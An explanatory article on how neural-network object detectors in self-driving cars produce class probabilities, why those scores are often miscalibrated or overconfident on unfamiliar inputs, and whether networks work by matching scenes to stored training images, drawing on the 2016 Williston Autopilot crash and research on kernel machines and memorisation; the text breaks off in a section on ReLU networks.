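# Object classification by neural networks in self-driving cars: class probabilities, unfamiliar inputs and the limits of matching to past images

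## How a detector turns a camera image into objects with class probabilities

Object detection means locating the objects in an image and naming their kinds. A self-driving car does this many times a second with its camera images, and usually with laser and radar measurements as well. It uses a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in this chain, called weights, so no programmer has to describe what a cyclist looks like. A detector is a network that takes an image or a laser scan and returns boxes around objects. Each box comes with a class, which is one of a fixed set of labels (pedestrian, cyclist, car and so on), and a confidence between 0 and 1.

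Read as a probability, a confidence of 0.84 for "pedestrian" means that about 84 of every 100 such boxes contain a pedestrian. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they will. That depends on how the network computes the number, what it was trained to optimize, and how closely the street resembles the training images.

Many vehicles on public roads use such networks. The robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, put the number of vehicles with the company's self-driving software at 1.3 million in a workshop talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

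### From pixels to candidate boxes

A computer represents an image as a grid of numbers. In a colour image, each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, as MIT's introductory lecture *Convolutional Neural Networks for End-to-End Learning of the Driving Task* explains. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter might cover 3 by 3 pixels in each of the three colours, giving it 27 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. It then moves the filter one step and repeats the calculation. A filter with negative weights in its left column and positive weights in its right column gives a large sum wherever the image goes from dark to light from left to right, which is one kind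 of vertical edge. The new grid, called a feature map, shows where in the image a pattern occurs and how strongly. The weights stay the same across the whole image, so the filter responds to an edge at the kerb in the same way as to one in the middle of the lane.

Each layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps and can respond to combinations of edges, and the layer after that can respond to combinations of those combinations. Pooling layers in between keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and discards the exact position of each pattern. Training sets the filter weights, so the filters detect whatever patterns helped with the training images rather than patterns chosen by hand.

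*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector whose steps are easy to follow and whose vocabulary the field still uses. The detector reduces a 1000 by 600 pixel image to a feature map of about 60 by 40 cells, one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction. It centres nine reference boxes, called anchors, on every cell, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 anchors (60 × 40 × 9). For each anchor, a small network attached to the map computes an objectness score, which is an estimate of whether the anchor holds an object of any class, and four numbers that move and stretch the anchor to fit the object better.

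The four numbers describe the box relative to the anchor. The horizontal shift is a fraction of the anchor's width, and the width output is the natural logarithm of the new width divided by the anchor's width. For an anchor 128 pixels wide and centred on pixel column 500, a shift of 0.1 puts the new centre at 500 + 0.1 × 128 = 512.8. A width output of −0.2 makes the box 128 × exp(−0.2), or about 105, pixels wide. Vertical position and height are calculated the same way, using the anchor's height.

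Most of the 20,000 boxes cover only road, sky or walls, and those that do cover a pedestrian come in clusters, each box a few pixels off from the next. A routine called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box among those left. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. With a limit of 0.7, Ren and colleagues had about 2,000 boxes left per image, and in most of their tests they passed only the 300 highest-scoring boxes to the next stage. The routine uses only overlap and score, not whether two boxes cover the same pedestrian. If one pedestrian is half hidden behind another, their boxes can overlap by more than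 the limit, and the routine then deletes one of the boxes even though each marks a different person.

For each remaining region, the detector cuts the matching piece out of the feature map, pools it to a fixed size and passes it through a few more layers. These layers output a probability for each object class and for "background", along with refined box coordinates, as *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016) summarises the design. Each class has its own coordinate output, according to the survey *Few-Shot Learning in Video and 3D Object Detection* (2025), so one region can yield a narrow box as a pedestrian and a wide one as a car. The detector then removes duplicates again and drops every box with confidence below a cut-off, such as 0.3. Later software never receives the dropped boxes, so choosing the cut-off is a safety decision.

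### Logits, softmax and sigmoid

The last layer gives one raw number per class, the logit. A logit can be negative or positive and has no upper limit. One of two functions turns logits z₁, z₂, … into values between 0 and 1:

softmax: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

sigmoid: pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

Suppose a box gets logits of 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for background. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is 64.7. Softmax divides each exponential by the sum and gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 (these add up to 0.99 because of rounding). The detector reports "pedestrian, 0.84".

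Softmax values always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 104, 102 and 101 also give 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, as do logits of −96, −98 and −99. The 0.84 therefore shows how far "pedestrian" is ahead of the other classes, but not whether the logits were high or low overall.

The sigmoid computes each class's score from that class's logit alone. For the same three logits it gives 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, which add up to 2.6. This compares only the functions, because a network trained with sigmoids would have produced different logits. With sigmoids, several classes can score high on one box, or all of them can score low. Low scores for every class mean background, so a detector with sigmoids needs no background class.

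Faster R-CNN uses a softmax for its classes. Ren and colleagues also used a two-class softmax to separate objects from non-objects, and noted that logistic regression, which uses a sigmoid, could do the same job. (A softmax over two logits equals the sigmoid of their difference.) Single-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and later members of the YOLO family, classify straight from the feature map without a separate region step, and usually use sigmoids. Most transformer-based driving detectors, described later, also use sigmoids, although DETR, the 2020 network from which they descend, used a softmax with a "no object" class.

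### Presence, class and box quality

A single confidence value can combine two scores, one for whether an object is present and one for which class it belongs to. In the softmax example, background has a score of 0.04, so the score for some object being present is 0.96. If background is excluded, pedestrian has a score of 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4) = 0.88. The reported pedestrian score of 0.84 is the product of 0.96 and 0.88.

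Some detectors, such as YOLOX, compute objectness and class score in separate outputs and multiply them to get a confidence. A confidence of 0.45 could come from an objectness of 0.95 and a pedestrian score of 0.47, which means something is very probably in the road but its class is unclear. It could also come from an objectness of 0.47 and a pedestrian score of 0.95, which means it is unclear whether anything is there. A driver would want to know which case applies, but the confidence alone does not distinguish them.

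A class probability does not measure how accurately the box is placed. A detector can be right to give "pedestrian" 0.95 and still place the pedestrian a metre too far away, which leaves a braking car a metre less to stop in than the box indicates. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses detectors that produce three-dimensional boxes and adds outputs for the expected error in each box's position, size and heading. It also scores the position of each correctly matched box from 1 for a perfect centre to 0 for a centre 2 metres off, so a box half a metre off gets 0.75.

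### What the training rewards

To train a detector, people draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label each box with its class. The detector processes an image, and a formula called the loss turns the difference between its output and the labels into one number. For the class, the usual loss is cross-entropy, or log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.17 when that probability is 0.84, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A second term penalises errors in the box coordinates. Backpropagation then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight in the network would raise or lower the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Ren and colleagues took 80,000 such steps to train their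 region network, the last 20,000 at a tenth of the earlier step size.

The anchors also need labels. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with some labelled box is above 0.7, or if it is the best-fitting anchor for a labelled box. Of the others, those with an IoU below 0.3 with every labelled box count as background, and the rest are left out of training. Because background anchors would far outnumber objects, Ren and colleagues sampled 256 anchors from each image, up to half of them objects. This changes what the score means, because objects make up a much larger share of the sample than of all the anchors in the image. An objectness of 0.5 that fits the sample is much too high as a frequency over all 20,000 anchors.

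Training on cross-entropy gives some justification for reading the scores as probabilities. Suppose 70 of every 100 boxes with a certain appearance hold a pedestrian, and the network has no feature that separates them, so it must give them all the same pedestrian score q. The average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The minimum, 0.61, is at q = 0.7, the true frequency. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, which *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) defines as a loss that is lowest when, and only when, the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on cross-entropy would therefore produce scores that match the true frequencies, for scenes drawn from the same source as the training images.

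Real training sets are finite, and their labels are one-hot, meaning 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, never a value like 0.7. A large network can overfit by picking up details that distinguish one training image from another, such as a certain hedge or shadow. Once it separates the 70 pedestrians from the 30 other boxes by such details, scores of 1 and 0 give the lowest loss on the training set. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the logits can lower the loss further. Doubling the logits of the earlier example to 8, 4 and 2 raises the score for pedestrian from 0.84 to 0.98 and lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02, although the order of the classes stays the same and the network has no new information about the box.

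*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) treats overconfidence as normal in deep classifiers. Label smoothing reduces it during training by replacing the 1 in each label with a lower value, such as 0.9. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that this shifts the network's confidence downward without aiming at the correct level. Temperature scaling, applied after training, divides all logits by a constant fitted on separate data. A body of benchmark studies covers this method.

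Many detectors do not use plain cross-entropy. The focal loss was made for single-stage detectors, which face thousands of easy background boxes per image. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is again the score of the correct label and γ is a setting. With γ = 2, a box that already has 0.9 on the correct label counts for a hundredth of its ordinary loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that this loss keeps the classes in the right order but is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. At the optimum, a top score between 0.5 and 1 is always below the true frequency. With two classes and γ = 2, their formula puts the best score at about 0.69 where the true frequency is 0.9, so even unlimited data would not make the score a probability. In practice, overfitting raises the scores, and they think this may be why others have found well-calibrated scores in networks trained with focal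 loss. The two errors may partly cancel on one dataset but not on the next.

### Precision, recall and average precision

Grading a detector requires a rule for when a detection is correct. In flat images, the usual rule requires the right class and an IoU above some limit, often 0.5. A box 60 pixels wide that sits 20 pixels to the side of the true one, at the same height and size, has an IoU of exactly 0.5. This rule is strict when applied to positions on the ground. A pedestrian takes up perhaps 60 centimetres of road, so a box 60 centimetres off has no overlap, though it may still be useful for braking. nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes on which many researchers test, uses the distance between centres instead, and Beemelmanns and colleagues cite a limit of 2 metres. The same detection can be wrong by one rule and right by the other, so any statement that "80% of detections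 at 0.8 are right" needs to include the matching rule.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A lower confidence cut-off lets more boxes through, which can only raise recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class. For example, a detector returns five boxes for a set of images that contains four pedestrians. The boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first, second and fourth are correct. Counting down from the highest confidence, the precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth pedestrian, which contributes zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean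 over all classes.

If the five confidences are changed to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, the order of the boxes stays the same and the average precision is still 0.69. But the mean confidence is now 0.97, while three of the five boxes are right. Dividing all five confidences by a hundred would also leave the average precision unchanged. Average precision uses the scores only to sort the boxes, so Charoenphakdee and colleagues class it as a ranking measure. A detector can therefore lead the benchmark tables with scores that are useless as probabilities. Researchers compete mostly on mAP, so they have had little pressure to notice this.

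Ren and colleagues switched off either the objectness scores or the box adjustments in their region network at test time, then passed its boxes to a fixed classifier. Removing either one lowered mean average precision (mAP), even with the other still in place. The 100 boxes with the highest objectness scores gave an mAP of 55.1%, compared with 44.6% for 100 boxes drawn at random from the same pool. With 300 boxes, leaving the anchors unadjusted lowered mAP from 56.8% to 52.1%.

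### From convolutional networks to object queries

Faster R-CNN finds boxes in a flat image, but a car needs to know where objects are on the road. *GraphBEV++* (2026) describes how camera detectors developed to provide this. Early ones added outputs for three-dimensional boxes to detectors built for flat images. In a later method called "lift, splat", the network estimates the distance to the visible surface for each cell of the image features and uses that estimate to spread the features along the line of sight. It then adds up the features that land in each square of a grid over the ground. The features from all cameras go into one map seen from above, called the bird's-eye view, and a detection head runs on that map much as it would on an image.

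DETR and its successors use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to propose objects without anchors. They start with a set of object queries, each a list of numbers (256 of them in the detector of Beemelmanns and colleagues) that represents one possible object. In a step called attention, the network compares each query with the features from all parts of all camera images, computes a weight for each comparison, and adds the weighted average of the features to the query. After several rounds, one head turns the query into class logits and another turns it into a box. Training pairs each labelled object with exactly one query and counts any further detection of it as an error, so the network produces few duplicates and does not need non-maximum suppression.

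Query-based detectors compute class scores in much the same way as older detectors. They produce logits for each query, convert them to scores with a sigmoid or softmax, and are trained with cross-entropy or focal loss. Their scores may therefore be unreliable as probabilities for the same reasons.

Both families are in use. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that driving research has rapidly adopted the object query. *DenseBEV* (2025) finds query-based detectors generally more efficient than those built on a full bird's-eye grid, though they may hold less information about the background, and tries to combine the two approaches. *TaCarla* (2026), which presents a driving dataset, still uses a purely convolutional detector as its working model, with an objectness output added because background far outnumbers objects. The newest designs combine detection with other tasks. In *Foundation4D*,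 Zhou (2026) runs one attention-based network over all cameras and several moments in time to produce boxes, distances and a map of occupied space. Training for these tasks together raised detection mAP by 1.2 points over training for detection alone.

There is less evidence on cars in service, and most of it comes from the companies, but it shows that convolution is still in use. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a custom chip for models "from sparse convolutions to dense transformers", in a vehicle with 13 cameras. For Apollo, the open driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, the course notes *Physical AI and Large Language Models in Autonomous Driving* list a YOLOX detector for cameras, another detector for lidar, and a bird's-eye-view network.

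### The detector's place in the car

In the classical design, the detector is an early stage of the driving system. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) supply the data. Waymo uses lidar for precise shape, cameras for signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar for measuring speed and for working in rain, fog or dust. Fusion combines data from the sensors, either by merging the boxes produced from each sensor or by merging features before any boxes are produced.

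Next, the tracker links detections over time into one moving object with a speed and a history. At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so objects shift between frames and the tracker has to match new boxes to existing tracks. It commonly requires several detections in a row before it adds a new object, and a few misses before it drops an old one. Path prediction then estimates where each tracked object will go in the next few seconds. This estimate depends on the class, because a cyclist and a pedestrian at the same spot have different likely paths. The planner uses all this information to set the car's own path, speed and braking, and a controller carries out the plan at the wheels.

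Companies have been combining these stages. Waymo says the industry once used separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, and that Waymo itself has moved to fewer, larger models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. The encoder still passes objects with classes to planning, but it now also passes embeddings, which are lists of numbers without a fixed human meaning. A decoder predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths for the car, and a separate layer checks those paths before the car follows them.

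Tesla has gone further, if its own account is accurate. The company's web page *AI & Robotics* describes the older design, with object detection on each camera, bird's-eye-view networks for objects in three dimensions, and 48 networks in a full build. Elluswamy's 2026 talk describes a single network that takes in camera video, maps and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. It also outputs vehicle detections, which engineers use to trace what went wrong when the car drives badly. In such a network, a false "car, 0.9" and a needless swerve may share a cause in earlier layers, but correcting the detection score alone would not correct the steering.

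## Does the network match a scene against stored pictures?

The trained detector in a self-driving car contains weights and no pictures, so it does not compare each camera image with a database of pictures and take the label of the closest one. That is still a popular explanation, and a sentence in a US government report on a fatal crash seems to support it. There is also a serious theoretical argument that networks do something close to matching.

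### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and went underneath, shearing off the car's roof and killing its driver. Neither the car's forward collision warning nor its automatic emergency braking activated, according to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stop paying attention to the road for long periods.

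NHTSA (2017), the US road safety regulator, examined the technology in the closing report of investigation PE16-007. The camera system ran on Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, which according to the report used "a large dataset of the rear images of vehicles" to classify targets. NHTSA adds in a footnote that the side of a tractor trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset. This description could easily give the impression that the car searched its pictures, found no trailer seen from the side, and so kept driving.

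The same report gives other reasons why the car did not brake. Automatic braking required the radar and the camera to agree, so even a camera that recognised trailer sides perfectly could not have triggered it alone. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the car's own direction, not across its path. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none had designed its emergency braking, up to model year 2016, to respond to crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a 2015 Tesla nor a 2015 Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

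NHTSA closed the investigation without identifying a defect, but noted that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. So the crash is weak evidence that missing pictures were the cause. It does show that a camera system can learn a much narrower category of targets than what a driver would call a vehicle.

### What happens to the training pictures

For a neural network, the phrase "uses a large dataset" means that engineers used the dataset beforehand to set the chip's classifier, not that the chip searches it while the car drives. During training, each image slightly adjusts the network's weights. The network then runs without the images, so deleting them all would not change any detection in a car already on the road.

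The network is too small to store all the images it was trained on. A million images of 1000 by 600 pixels, at three bytes per pixel, take up 1.8 terabytes. A detector with 50 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, or one nine-thousandth of that. Ordinary image compression would narrow the gap but not close it. The detector also takes the same time to process an image whether it was trained on a thousand pictures or a million, while a plain search through a database takes longer as the database grows.

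An engineer can remove a picture with the wrong label from a database by deleting its entry. In a network, the picture's effect is spread over millions of weights and mixed with the effects of all the other pictures. To remove that effect, or to add pictures of the sides of trailers, engineers normally have to change the training set, retrain the network and send the new weights to the cars.

### Matching against a map

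Some driving systems do compare the scene with stored data, but they do so to locate the car. The NTSB report on a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes how Uber's test cars did this. Staff first drove a car manually along each route while its lidar, cameras and other sensors recorded the surroundings. The company used these recordings to build a detailed map of lane markings, kerbs, traffic signals, signs, slopes, curves and fixed objects such as buildings. On later drives, the system kept checking the car's position by matching the features its sensors detected to those on the map. It relied mainly on lidar for this and used GPS only to find the car's position when automated driving began.

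Comparing a street with a stored map is matching in the everyday sense, and it can fail, for instance when roadworks have changed the street. The map also does not show a pedestrian who is crossing now. Uber's system used a separate process to detect and classify such objects.

### Matching feature vectors

The closest real counterpart to the database account compares feature vectors instead of pictures. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for an image. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, run every training image through a trained network, take the vector from the last layer before the logits, scale it to length 1 and store it. For a new image, they compute the scaled vector in the same way and measure its distance to every stored vector. If the k-th smallest distance is above a threshold,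 they treat the image as unknown.

With vectors of only two numbers, (3, 4) scales to (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 3) scales to (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away. A third vector, (−4, 3), scales to (−0.8, 0.6), which is 1.41 away from the first. If the store holds only the first vector, a test with k = 1 and a threshold of 0.5 would accept the second and reject the third.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold using only familiar data. It computes the distance from each stored vector to its k-th nearest neighbour, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and uses the one below which a chosen share falls. With 1,000 stored vectors and a 5% error allowance, the threshold is the 950th distance. About one familiar input in twenty is then labelled unknown, so a car with twenty ordinary objects in view would get one false "unknown" per image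 on average.

The search also takes memory and time. Sun and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes and about 1,000 training images per class. Each vector had 2,048 numbers, so at four bytes per number the stored vectors take up about 8 gigabytes. The search raised processing time from 7.04 to 10.31 milliseconds per image. Using a random 1% of the vectors worked about as well and brought the time back to 7.04 milliseconds. One version used a network trained to place images of the same class close together. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, it still accepted 38% of unfamiliar ones on average. Suppressing unusually high values in the vectors lowered this to 26%.

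Each part of a street scene has to be compared separately, since a strange object may fill only a corner of the image. In *Far Away in the Deep Space*, Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) stored 100,000 vectors from driving images and scored each location in a new image by its average distance to the three nearest stored vectors. If the network computes one vector per 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 3,600 vectors, and an exact search has to compute 360 million distances. Accuracy was still rising at a million stored vectors, but the extra computation made that size less attractive. The method was weaker on very small objects because each vector covers a whole patch of the image.

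The choice of network affected the results more than the search did. On a benchmark of road photographs with animals and unusual vehicles, the distance score of Galesso and colleagues reached an average precision of 79.5% with vectors from a transformer and 27.8% with vectors from an older convolutional network. Two scenes count as similar only if the network has learned features that place their vectors close together. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) extends the comparison to every layer and shows engineers which training examples support a given label. All these methods add the search to a trained network, and an ordinary detector runs without it.

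### The kernel-machine argument

The best theoretical case for the matching view comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is a method that really does keep training examples. It compares a new input x with the stored examples x₁ to xₘ and adds up the results:

y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₘK(x, xₘ) + b

The kernel K measures similarity, the coefficients a₁ to aₘ set how much each example counts, and b is a constant. Domingos argues that a network's output can be written in nearly this form, whatever layers it has.

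In each training step, gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of contributions, one from each training example. The resulting change in the network's output for a new input x is also a sum with one term per example. Each term depends on how much a weight change that raises the output for that example also raises the output for x. After all the steps, the network's output for x is its starting output for x plus a sum over the training examples.

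For example, a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, outputs w₁ times the first input number plus w₂ times the second. Both weights start at 0. Example A is the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 1, and example B is (0, 1) with the correct answer −1. One training step on both examples, with a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, changes the weights to 0.1 and −0.1. For a new input (0.8, 0.6), the output is then 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. Comparing the new input with the examples gives the same result. Its similarity to A, measured by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, is 0.8, and its similarity to B is 0.6. Multiplying each similarity by the learning rate and that example's correct answer, then adding, gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) × 0.6 = 0.02. The trained model computes this output from its weights alone, without the examples.

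Domingos measures how similar two inputs are to a deep network with what he calls the path kernel. It takes the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at each input, multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum is accumulated over the whole course of training. Because the kernel compares gradients rather than pixels, two images that look quite different can be close by this measure. Domingos describes the weights as a "superposition" of the training examples, all stored and matched at once. In his view, this explains why networks often fail on inputs far from any training example.

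As Domingos points out, the coefficients and b in his formula depend on the new input x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are constants once training is over. His version therefore loses much of an ordinary kernel machine's predictability. With a common kernel that shrinks with distance as exp(−d²/2), similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and about 0.000004 at a distance of 5, so the output far from all the examples is close to the constant b. The path kernel does not imply a similar rule for inputs far from the examples.

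In *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) find the changing coefficients hard to interpret. They show that the rate at which the output changes at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine, while the finished network is the accumulation of many of them. They could not derive a corresponding result for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues object that the proof assumes infinitely small training steps, and that the steps used in practice introduce significant error. They also note that the result is an ensemble of kernel machines, with no single kernel to analyse. To fix these problems, they derive an exact kernel for classifiers trained on cross-entropy, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input. In their demonstration,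 confidence was high in regions far from the training points, which most people would not expect of a system that looks up similar cases.

The network therefore compares a scene with its training examples only in the limited sense that every output can be traced back to them mathematically. The measure of similarity also comes from training, and nobody can tell from it which street scenes a detector will treat as alike.

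### Memorising rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a different argument for the matching view. Feldman calls a label memorised if networks trained with the example usually get it right and networks trained without it usually get it wrong. Suppose 95% of networks trained with a picture of a cyclist on a cargo tricycle label it correctly, and 20% of networks trained without it do. The memorisation value is the difference, 0.75. A network that has memorised the label cannot necessarily reproduce the picture.

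Feldman argues that a learner must fit even one-off training examples to be accurate. Classes consist of many subgroups, a few common and most rare, so a training set will contain some subgroups only once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will not matter again, while others represent subgroups that will appear in use. A learner cannot tell the two apart from one example, so it must fit them all to benefit from the useful ones. In Feldman's example with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 samples, where a subgroup's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank, about 17% of the samples are the only one from their subgroup. A learner that does not fit the training data well has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

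*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) reports experiments in which some memorised examples significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. A network may therefore classify a rare object much as a lookup would, by giving it the label of one memorised example that it resembles. But *SoK* (2023), a review of the research, notes that networks also memorise mislabelled and useless examples, and that some memorised examples don't help with any test image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

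### Why more pictures cannot cover every scene

If the network worked by looking up stored pictures, a large enough collection might solve the problem, but it would take far too long to record. Suppose ten things about a scene matter: the kind of object, its pose, size, colour and distance, how much of it is hidden, the light, the weather, the road surface and the background. With twenty possible values for each, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, combinations. A camera that recorded a new combination every second would need about 325,000 years to record them all.

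The 1.3 million cars that Tesla says have its self-driving software would need three months to record every combination of factors, if they drove day and night and never recorded the same one twice. Two more factors with twenty values each would raise that to about a hundred years. In real traffic it would take even longer, because the same common scenes mostly repeat.

Rare objects are a separate difficulty. If cars meet a certain object at random once per million kilometres on average, the chance that a million kilometres of recordings do not contain it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance that it appears exactly once, making it one of Feldman's single examples, is also about 37%. Three million kilometres reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, but an object ten times rarer still has a 74% chance of being absent. However large the collection, it probably lacks some objects,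 and cars may meet such objects fairly often even if each one is rare.

### Combinations that training did not include

Detectors work as well as they do because they don't need a picture of every combination. A filter that responds to a wheel can respond whether the wheel is in front of a hedge or a wall. If each of the ten factors affected the image independently, the network would have to learn 10 × 20 = 200 values instead of 10¹³ combinations. This is the best case, because real factors interact. For example, low sun and a wet road together produce glare that neither would alone. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help, because a network may be able to combine rare features that appeared in separate training examples.

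Courtois and colleagues tested how far such generalisation goes. They trained a network to take rows of 128 digits, ten of them ones and the rest zeros, and fill in the stretches between successive pairs of ones. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ such rows, and the network trained on 10,000. One design, built so that it could represent the exact rule, learned it. Its error was one in ten million on rows with twenty ones, twice as many as in training, which it could not have achieved by storing the 10,000 training rows. When the researchers added more layers, the network learned only an approximation, and its error rose from about 0.0001 on rows with four ones to about 0.01 on rows with twenty.

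In a second experiment, the network received an image of a shape's outline and had to fill it in, after training on 10,000 examples. A simple rule for this task is to go along each row of pixels and switch between outside and inside at every border. The network reached an overlap of 99.80% with the correct answer and filled several tricky new shapes perfectly, but on a still more complicated shape the overlap fell to 51%. What it had learned evidently worked for shapes of roughly the familiar complexity, and the high test score did not show where it would stop working. Courtois and colleagues take the failure as support for Domingos. The failure fits his account, but the network's success on other new shapes shows that it can do a lot without a stored match.

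A network is most likely to generalise poorly when a scene contains something unfamiliar, rather than a new mixture of familiar things, or when it lacks a feature that always accompanied a class in training. A network that has seen cyclists only on roads may rely on the road to recognise a cyclist. In the Williston case, training on more rear views in more kinds of weather would have covered more conditions, but it would still not have taught the system to detect the side of a trailer.

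### "No match"

A lookup program can return "no match" if a scene is too far from the nearest stored vector, and engineers can decide beforehand that the car should then slow down. They can also give a classifier an extra label for unfamiliar inputs. Uber's system had the class "other" for unknown objects, according to the NTSB, but the rest of the software then needed a rule for how those objects would move.

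A plain classifier can only use the labels it was trained on. If those are pedestrian, cyclist, car and background, its softmax must divide a total probability of 1 among the four, even when the object is a fallen mattress. Only "background" doesn't name a road user, and it is also the label for an empty road.

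## What theory says about confidence in familiar and unfamiliar scenes

### Why softmax cannot express "none of these"

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, since a constant added to all of them cancels out of the fraction. Logits of 2, 0 and −1 for pedestrian, cyclist and background give the pedestrian the same 0.84 as 4, 2 and 1 did earlier, although the evidence for every class is weaker. If an unfamiliar object such as the mattress lowers all the logits equally, the confidence does not change.

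An explicit background class helps with whatever counted as background in training, such as road, sky, walls and unlabelled objects. A mattress gets a high background logit only if its features resemble theirs. Otherwise background is just another class sharing the same total probability, and its logit can fall with the rest, as it did here from 1 to −1. Even a high background score doesn't help the car, because the detector then drops the box.

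With separate sigmoids, the scores do fall when the logits drop. The pedestrian score falls from 0.98 to 0.88, the cyclist score falls from 0.88 to 0.50, and the score of a third class with the last logit would fall from 0.73 to 0.27. With low enough logits, every score would be near 0. But low scores for every class already mean background, so sigmoids alone cannot distinguish an unknown kind of object from background. Ordinary training also doesn't push the logits down for objects that never appeared in the training data.

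*Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) describes softmax's restriction to known classes as a closed-world assumption. It also traces overconfidence to how a network computes its logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the feature vector's entries plus a constant, which does not measure how far the vector lies from those of the training images.

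The energy score, a common alternative to softmax, recovers the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It is the natural logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. The score is 4.17 for logits of 4, 2 and 1, and 2.17 for logits of 2, 0 and −1, so a threshold of 3 would separate the two cases. Such a threshold can flag unfamiliar objects only if they produce low logits.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

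Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that if you multiply all the numbers in almost any input to a ReLU classifier by the same factor, the softmax score of some class approaches 1 as the factor grows without limit.

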